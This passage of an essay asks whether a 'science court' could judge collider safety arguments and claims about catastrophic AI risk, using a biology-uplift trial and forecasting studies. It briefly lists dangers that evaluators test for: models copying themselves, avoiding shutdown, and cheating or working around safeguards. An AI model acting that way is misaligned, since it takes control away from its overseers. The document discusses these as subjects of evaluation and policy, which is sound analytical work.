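The other guess, the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is the weak spot in the calculation. Ord and colleagues concede that it is the hardest term to estimate. That chance could be small, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If it were 1 in a million, the total would be about 1 in 500 million, just twice the reviewers' figure. Defenders of the colliders could reasonably say that the flaws found so far support the lower guess, since none of them overturned the conclusion.

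They could also offer several independent arguments, as Steven Giddings and Mangano did for black holes in 2008. The two argued that any black holes a collider made should evaporate. If such holes did not evaporate, those made by cosmic rays would probably carry an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped them, and it has survived. If the holes were also neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see. Ord and colleagues thought this made the case considerably stronger, but they still wanted more analysis before CERN went ahead.

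CERN went ahead, and both colliders have since run for years without disaster. Anyone would have expected that whether the chance was 1 in a million or 1 in a billion.

### How much would a panel help?

A science court could improve the estimate by catching flawed arguments. Its judges would also make mistakes, which the same kind of arithmetic can account for. Suppose, again only for illustration, that after hearing both sides the judges approve 95 per cent of sound arguments and 10 per cent of flawed ones.

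Out of a million safety arguments like the one above, 1,000 would be flawed and 999,000 sound. The judges would approve 100 of the flawed ones and 949,050 of the sound ones, so about 1 in 9,500 approved arguments would be flawed. They would reject 900 flawed arguments and 49,950 sound ones.

| | Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' own figure | not counted | 1 in 1 billion |
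| Before the hearing | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| After the judges approve | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 9.4 million |
| After the judges reject | 1 in 56 | 1 in 56,000 |

The hearing is worth holding because approval reduces the estimated risk nearly tenfold. But the reduced estimate is still about 100 times the figure the reviewers claimed, so an official would be wrong to report that a science court had confirmed a risk of 1 in a billion.

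A rejection is even easier to misunderstand. Flawed arguments are rare, so about 98 per cent of the arguments these judges reject would be sound. Newspapers would presumably report that a court had found the collider unsafe, when it had found only a reason to check the argument again. A good panel would publish the suspected flaw and let the physicists try to repair it, as they did with the Moon argument.

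More hearings might reduce the chance of disaster. If three separate panels approved the argument and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance would fall to about 1 in 460 million. But their mistakes would probably be related. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the planet's heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody could have corrected him in cross-examination, because nobody had discovered radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. If all the flaws the first panel misses are of this sort, the other two will miss them too, and the chance will stay at about 1 in 10 million.

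A hearing should therefore be much better at finding a mistake like the one in the Castle Bravo calculation than at finding a gap in physics itself. Another expert might have asked about the ingredient that the Castle Bravo calculation neglected. For a gap in physics, the judges could at least list the theories that the argument needs and say which ones nobody has tested. For black holes, Hawking radiation would have been at the top of the list.

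### A critic who does not believe in the danger

The task force wanted case managers who already held the views they argued, which would have been nearly impossible for colliders. In *the end of the world as*, a columnist for Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, describes consulting the university's experimental physicists after reading Posner. They unanimously rejected Posner's estimate. Kent and Calogero were the obvious candidates to argue for danger, but neither thought the danger was large.

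So the laboratory or the government would have had to pay somebody to act as the critic. Murrie's experiment with forensic experts suggests that people lean towards whoever hires them. That bias is a problem in a murder trial, but it would be useful here because everybody qualified already leans the other way. The critic would need months to work, full access to the calculations, and some assurance that the job would not harm his or her career.

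A science court would also be cheap. Calogero said he would be disturbed if spending on estimating the risk was less than a few per cent of spending on the experiment. Three per cent of RHIC's $600 million construction cost would have been $18 million. Parson guesses that actual spending on avoiding the risk, including the cost of any small delay, was between $100,000 and a few million dollars.

Finding judges would be harder. Calogero admitted that those who know most about an experiment are often the most eager to see its results. Judges from a rival laboratory could also be biased. A delay at Brookhaven might have benefited CERN, and a group associated with CERN found the flaw in the Moon argument. But CERN was planning heavy-ion collisions of its own, so its physicists had reason to want the public to think such machines safe, a shared prejudice that neither side would object to.

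The best panel would probably have combined an astrophysicist who did not use colliders, a nuclear physicist from outside the big laboratories, a statistician, and an engineer who studied how complicated systems fail. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiment, and Ord and colleagues thought the remaining questions needed expertise beyond theoretical physics. Such judges might not be able to check the theory of strange matter themselves, but they could check whether anyone independent had repeated the calculations and whether two supposedly separate arguments used the same assumption.

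Ordinary courts have not filled this role. Federal lawsuits to stop colliders all failed, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe*. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) discusses Johnson's view that judges must be ready to step in, and the worry that this would encourage frivolous objectors.

### Who has to prove what?

Nobody can prove that a collider's risk is zero or show that it is substantial, so the decision would depend on who had the burden of proof. If the critics had it, every collider would run. If the laboratory had it, somebody would have to say how small a risk was acceptable, and the proposed limits differ enormously.

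| Rule | Highest acceptable chance of destroying the Earth, per year |
|---|---|
| No greater than the risk from a large asteroid | about 1 in a billion |
| Calogero's suggestion | 1 in a trillion |
| Kent, from British rules on radioactive waste | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| Kent, counting future generations | 1 in 10²² |

Kent based his first figure on British policy, which did not accept a yearly risk above 1 in a million of a waste-site accident that might kill about five people. To keep expected deaths within the same limit, a risk to six billion people has to be about a billion times smaller. His second figure counts the people who would live over the next billion years. He rejected the asteroid rule, because an unavoidable natural risk does not usually excuse adding an avoidable one.

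American agencies were also inconsistent. Johnson notes that the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act against private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. But the Department of Energy let its own collider start after modelling put the chance of a far worse outcome at no more than 1 in 10,000.

The illustrative figure after a successful hearing, about 1 in 10 million, is too high for every rule in the table. If the laboratory had to meet one of these rules, and officials counted the chance of a mistaken argument as Ord and colleagues recommend, no hearing could be enough, because people are not reliable enough to reduce the chance of an overlooked error to one in a trillion. Requiring the laboratory to meet such a rule would therefore amount to banning the experiment.

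Some people think this approach is absurd because, if tiny chances of enormous harm count, they might forbid almost anything. Philosophers call this objection Pascal's mugging, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses it. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of ending the world, and that refusing to drop it is just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. This answer suggests that the judges could usefully say whether a proposed disaster has a definite mechanism and which known facts count against each step. They would have found that the strangelet disaster had a definite mechanism but that known facts counted strongly against it.

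The remaining choice is about values. Parson thinks the collider decision was really about whether a society should prefer restraint or the bold pursuit of knowledge, and that people would construct the numbers afterwards to justify their choice. If so, a science court could have kept them from presenting the choice as a calculation, but somebody would still have had to make it. Calogero asked why Americans alone should decide about an experiment on Long Island that put everybody at risk. Kantrowitz's plan doesn't resolve this, because he assumed that the government receiving the facts also represented the people who would bear the harm.

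## Could a science court judge claims about catastrophic AI risk?

Physicists could inspect a collider before anyone switched it on, but in 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler adapted Kantrowitz's idea to technologies that did not exist yet. His book *Engines of Creation* was mainly about machines built from individual molecules, but it also discussed artificial intelligence that could design new technology faster than people can. He thought a society facing such inventions would need reliable facts about them early.

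Drexler called his hearing a "fact forum". Constantin's *Who Wants Stricter Rules?* quotes his description at length. Each side lists what it sees as the key facts, most important first. A referee leads both sides through argument, cross-examination and negotiation to find wording they both accept. A technical panel then writes opinions on any remaining disputes. Drexler thought the result might look like a set of journal articles followed by a short review, with no advice on policy.

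This drew partly on a version Kantrowitz had published in 1979. A mediator would try to narrow each disputed statement before and after cross-examination, and the judges would write opinions only on what was still in dispute.

Drexler also did not want the government to be the only host. He feared that "centralized power tends to beget lumbering monsters", and that a single science court agency would leave no room for better designs. He preferred universities, and pointed to the Love Canal hearing at Berkeley, where a geneticist and a biochemist agreed on eleven statements of fact before a panel of graduate students. He argued that a private forum would need no legal power as long as people found it more credible than any company or campaign group. That is a reasonable hope when both sides have the evidence, but AI companies often have most of it, and a forum without legal power could not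 make them share it.

### Few proposals for AI

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for a science court on AI risk between 2023 and 2026. Several writers proposed something similar but changed an essential part. An article in Lawfare suggests that AI developers set up internal courts, with perhaps five to seven full-time staff, to interpret the written rules a company gives its models. The judges would do the questioning themselves. Constantin proposes using Kantrowitz's procedure to judge scientists accused of misconduct. Her jurors would come from outside the accused person's profession, and she suggests choosing people without college degrees who can pass a test of logic and reading. Undark's *Could ‘Science Courts’ help build public trust?* (2024) proposes citizen juries and does not mention AI.

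People who wanted an official judgement on AI risk mostly looked to climate science for a model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI (2023)* proposed an international commission of experts on the most advanced systems, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy (2025)* asked the field's best-known conference to learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Both plans aim for consensus, and the earlier one also wanted experts who work at the cutting edge. The 1976 task force would have kept many of those experts from serving as judges, because they work on the disputed question, often for the companies concerned.

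A consensus report is most useful where experts already agree, but on AI they agree least about the worst outcomes. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 article in *Science*, separates harms that AI already causes, such as scams and fake sexual images, from those for which there is only partial evidence, such as AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems. Experts make very different predictions about the second group.

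### Which claims could the judges hear?

The more useful distinction for a science court is between claims people can test now and claims about systems nobody has built. Many arguments about catastrophe include both.

| Claim | What the judges could examine |
|---|---|
| AI helps novices do laboratory biology | Trials that compare people with and without AI |
| A current model can copy itself to other computers and avoid shutdown | Tests in a closed environment |
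| Current models cheat or work around safeguards | Records of what the models did |
| A system far more capable than people would try to take power | Indirect evidence from weaker systems, and theory |
| AI will cause human extinction by 2100 | Forecasts and the arguments behind them |

The judges could still help with the last two rows. *Why They Disagree (2025)* breaks public arguments about AI risk into factual, definitional or evaluative premises. One of these arguments comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who thinks the fear of extinction is unfounded. He relies on the rule that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof", which the judges would strike out because it puts the burden of proof on one side.

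The judges could also consider Andreessen's premise that the fear of AI contradicts itself. He says that worriers imagine an AI clever enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind obedience to a rule sends it off course. The opposing case manager would answer that a system can be very good at reaching a goal its makers never meant to give it. The judges could decide whether the two ideas are consistent without predicting anything, and their ruling would at least eliminate a bad argument from one side.

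Andreessen also treats claims without testable hypotheses as closer to religion than science. If the judges adopted that definition of science, they would never hear the last claim in the table. Their choice of definition would settle the dispute, and the task force's ban on value-laden statements might not prevent this.

### Novices in a laboratory

Suppose a government has to decide whether AI companies must block detailed help with laboratory biology, because an untrained person might use it to make a dangerous virus. No ethical experiment can test this directly, but the science court's organisers could ask whether AI helps novices complete laboratory tasks similar to those involved in making one.

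*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks that together imitated the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

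Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three of the trial's core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not significant.

Under the 1976 procedure, a case manager who thought the danger serious and one who thought it exaggerated would exchange statements about this trial. They could probably both accept these:

- People with AI did not complete the core tasks more often than people without it.
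- So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time.
- Nobody in the trial had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry a whole project through from start to finish.
- The models dated from mid-2025.

The judges would also object to the paper's phrase "modest performance benefit", because whether a benefit is modest depends on how much harm it could do, as with "negligible" in the invented radiation case. The case manager would have to give the number instead.

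The case managers would first dispute that number. The worried one would point out that the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The sceptical case manager would answer that the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and that the estimate's range, 0.74 to 2.62, allowed for no benefit or even a slight handicap. Both would be right, and the judges could report all of this, including the upper end of the range, which an official deciding about viruses would want to know.

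The verdict on one task, growing human cells, depends on the standard of evidence. Some 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent (p = 0.025). A panel that applied the 5 per cent rule would find an effect only in the second comparison. The researchers also tested four tasks separately, which gives about a 19 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent.

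Cross-examination might also cover the trial's funding. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, helped to fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Sentinel Bio, another funder, also had a representative on the board. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the design, and the blinding would have made it hard to favour either result. But the trial's funding did not quite meet the task force's standard that money should come from a source with no stake.

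### How long would the ruling last?

The case managers would argue hardest about newer models. In the trial, the AI often gave wrong answers when asked to analyse genetic sequences or recommend materials. The worried side would say that later models make fewer such mistakes. The sceptical side would reply that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. They would add that this is probably because people learn manual skills by watching someone, and that improving the AI's written answers would not change that. Questioning could not settle this, so the judges could only recommend another trial.

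Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". New models from two of the companies appeared before the trial ended, the second four days before the last session. The paper came out six months later, and by June 2026 Anthropic had released its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. A ruling that "AI does not help novices" would have been out of date by the time the judges signed it. If the judges limited their ruling to mid-2025 models, it would stay true, but officials would be deciding about other models.

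The best remedy would be for judges to name the models they had evidence about and say what would make the ruling lapse, such as a new model that scored much higher on the written biology tests the researchers had used to choose theirs. Somebody would then have to repeat the trial, with roughly 500 to 600 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 per cent success rate. That is expensive for an answer that would last perhaps a year. The standing bench Kantrowitz proposed in 1975, which the task force dropped, makes more sense here than a new panel for each case, because the same judges could update their own finding.

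The two sides could also commit to predictions before a study. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (top performers in forecasting competitions) predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the other group would finish the core tasks. Their predictions were far too high for both groups and wrong about the gap between them. If the case managers had publicly made such predictions and said what each result would mean, either would have found it harder to explain the outcome away.

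### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

Nobody can run an experiment to find out whether AI will destroy humanity. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his post drew more than 110 million views, and readers learned that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, or higher. Those readers had about as much basis for judging the estimates as the member of Congress who faced eight Nobel laureates on each side had for judging that dispute.

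The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried to find out where such numbers come from by holding a tournament in 2022 in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

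In the spring of 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree look for the evidence that would change their minds. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven worried experts spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. They had to forecast "existential catastrophe", which meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

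| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI exceeds people at over 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
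| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

At the end, the worried group's estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptical group's. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates gave a reason from outside the discussions: politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

This result is discouraging for anyone who expects a hearing to bring experts together. Mazur's power-line experts had partly misunderstood each other, but here each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and the gap remained. The sample was small, and the institute found the worried experts through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and through the effective altruism community, which has long taken AI risk seriously. Another group of experts might have started closer to the sceptics. The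 study shows that informed people can remain this far apart, but not that AI experts in general share the views of these eleven.

### What would change their minds

At Berkeley in 1983, according to Reason, the two scientists listed disputed issues on which new evidence might sway them. Rosenberg and colleagues called such an issue a crux, and asked each person for numerical estimates of how likely a given event was by 2030 and how likely catastrophe would be with and without that event.

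They illustrate what a useful crux looks like with a worried participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent. The event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2 per cent, and if it does not, the estimate rises to 29.7. These have to average out to the starting figure:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

Good news would change this person's mind a great deal, but the person does not expect it. This is partly why no single event seemed likely to bring the two groups closer to agreement.

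One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Sceptics would worry more if testers found these abilities, and the worried group would worry somewhat less if years passed without such a finding.

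The remaining gap came largely from beliefs that nobody can check by 2030. The groups disagreed about when AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well societies would respond. These disagreements reflected more general attitudes. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly, as it usually has. The worried group started from the fact that humans, a more intelligent species, had wiped out many large mammals. They were also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps.

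Scientist-judges could do little about general attitudes. Physicists assessing collider risks could compare the machine's collisions with those of cosmic rays, which were similar enough for people to argue about the differences. The extinction of mammoths is a much looser comparison for AI risk, and a judge who found it persuasive could not show a colleague why, as an astronomer can by pointing to a surviving star.

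An honest panel would therefore have to report that it mostly does not know, and a single probability conveys that badly. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that officials ask separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not. In its method, belief is the weight of evidence for the claim, and plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against it. If a panel gave a tenth of the total weight to evidence for a catastrophe, three tenths to evidence against it, and left six tenths undecided, belief would be 0.1 and plausibility 0.7. The gap between the two would show an official how much is unknown, which a single figure of 25 per cent would hide. The judges could still disagree about the weights.

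Some of the disagreement may also matter less than it seems. One sceptic in the study said 1 per cent was a high risk. Another thought the response should be the same whether the chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying was 1 per cent or 25 per cent. A panel might help an official more by getting both case managers to accept a statement about which precautions would reduce the risk than by continuing to refine the probability.

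### What later forecasts added

By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions from the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well and that both had underestimated progress in AI. Judges therefore could not use the record so far to decide whose forecast for 2100 to trust. Forecasters who underestimate what AI can do may still overestimate how much it helps people, as the survey for the biology trial suggests.

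The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and at 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly. These figures do not show that the experts have moved towards the 2023 sceptics, because the panel had different members and the catastrophe is much less complete than extinction.

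The panel agreed more about smaller disasters. Experts gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, superforecasters gave 70 per cent, and the public gave 35 per cent. A science court could add a statement about disasters of this size to its list of agreed statements, which would correct a common impression that the experts disagree about everything.

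### Reports, panels and embedded assessors

By late 2026 several bodies were examining the dangers of AI. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, grew out of a summit that the British government held in 2023. More than 100 experts contribute, and governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts. The United Nations General Assembly created a separate scientific panel in August 2025. Its 40 members summarise research each year to inform policy, but they may not prescribe it. Kantrowitz proposed a similar limit for the science court, which would judge disputed facts and leave policy decisions to others.

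In the other two arrangements, outside evaluators work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

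| | Opposing advocates | Neutral judges | Public questioning | Company evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | No | Experts write and review it, with no separate bench | No | Mostly what companies publish |
| UN scientific panel | No | Members serve as individuals, with no separate bench | No hearing; governments can discuss the report | No power to demand it |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Independent staff, whom the company admits | No | Extensive |
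| OpenAI's assessors | No | Independent groups, whom the company admits | No | Within the agreed scope |

None of the four has opposing advocates, and in all of them the people who examine the evidence also write the conclusions, an arrangement Kantrowitz objected to in 1967. The two international bodies can take a broad view but depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The assessors can see much more, but the firms they assess grant that access. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its examiners, an AI company can decline to renew the arrangement if it dislikes what its assessors publish, and the assessors know this.

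The assessors would still make a science court much better. METR's staff, for example, could tell both case managers which tests Anthropic had run. The assessors would be better as witnesses than as judges, because an outside critic could then ask what they had not had time to examine and a company scientist could challenge their methods, while neither the critic nor the scientist would write the ruling.

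### Secrecy, speed and attendance

Drexler traced Kantrowitz's interest in fair procedure to the Moon programme. With the support of an expert committee, Kantrowitz had argued for launching parts on several smaller rockets and joining them in orbit, which he thought would save billions of dollars. The report was put in a White House safe, and nobody answered his argument. He later said that when officials classify technical information, criticism "inevitably degrades to a contest between competing authorities".

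AI companies have some better reasons for secrecy, since full disclosure of a dangerous-capability test could teach people how to cause harm, and details of a model are valuable to competitors. Kantrowitz faced a similar problem in cryptography, where he wanted open discussion of the principles while governments kept their codes secret. The biology trial shows that this can work, because its advisory board considered the ethical risks of publication and approved a paper that gives the design, the numbers and the failures. The judges could read material that has to stay private in a closed session with both case managers. The judges, rather than the company, would then have to decide what to leave out of the published report.

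Keeping up with AI would be harder for a science court. A 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, compares science to a court that excludes some good evidence to guard against bias. This caution causes delay. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius first estimated in 1896 how carbon dioxide would warm the planet, 94 years before the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. AI can change faster than even a good experiment can measure it. METR found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When it tried to test tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their normal tasks without AI.

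Governments may not wait for a science court's findings. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had already been released. A hearing that takes weeks could not precede every such order, but the court could review an order afterwards. It could also prepare general findings in advance, as Field recommended for agencies that write rules, so that officials would not have to start from nothing with each new model.

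AI companies might also decline to take part. In the small trials, the side that was winning the policy fight had needed prodding, and an AI company free to release its models has little to gain from a hearing. When Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the company asked the judge to exclude Stuart Russell, a well-known professor of AI, as an expert witness. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that OpenAI's lawyers called his views "speculative" and "alarmist", although the company's chief executive had signed a warning about extinction. Lawyers try to exclude the other side's experts in most big cases, so the request is weak evidence of what OpenAI believes, but it does suggest that an AI company would fight hard over the choice of case manager.

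The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, excluded testimony about extinction from the OpenAI trial because the claims before her concerned a charitable trust. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*, she acknowledged that a federal court may one day hold a trial on whether AI has damaged humanity. Such a trial would come after the damage, too late to help with the claims that frighten people most.

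A government that could block a model's release could require the company to attend a hearing first, much as the energy department required fusion researchers to defend their designs. Governments may soon have this power, since the median expert in the 2026 survey gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a release on safety grounds by 2030. The burden of proof would then become an issue again. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy (2025)* argues that if regulators must have strong evidence before they act, they may never be able to collect it. The answer may be two standards of evidence. Fairly weak evidence could be enough to make a company open its records and answer questions, while the government would need much stronger evidence to keep the model off the market.
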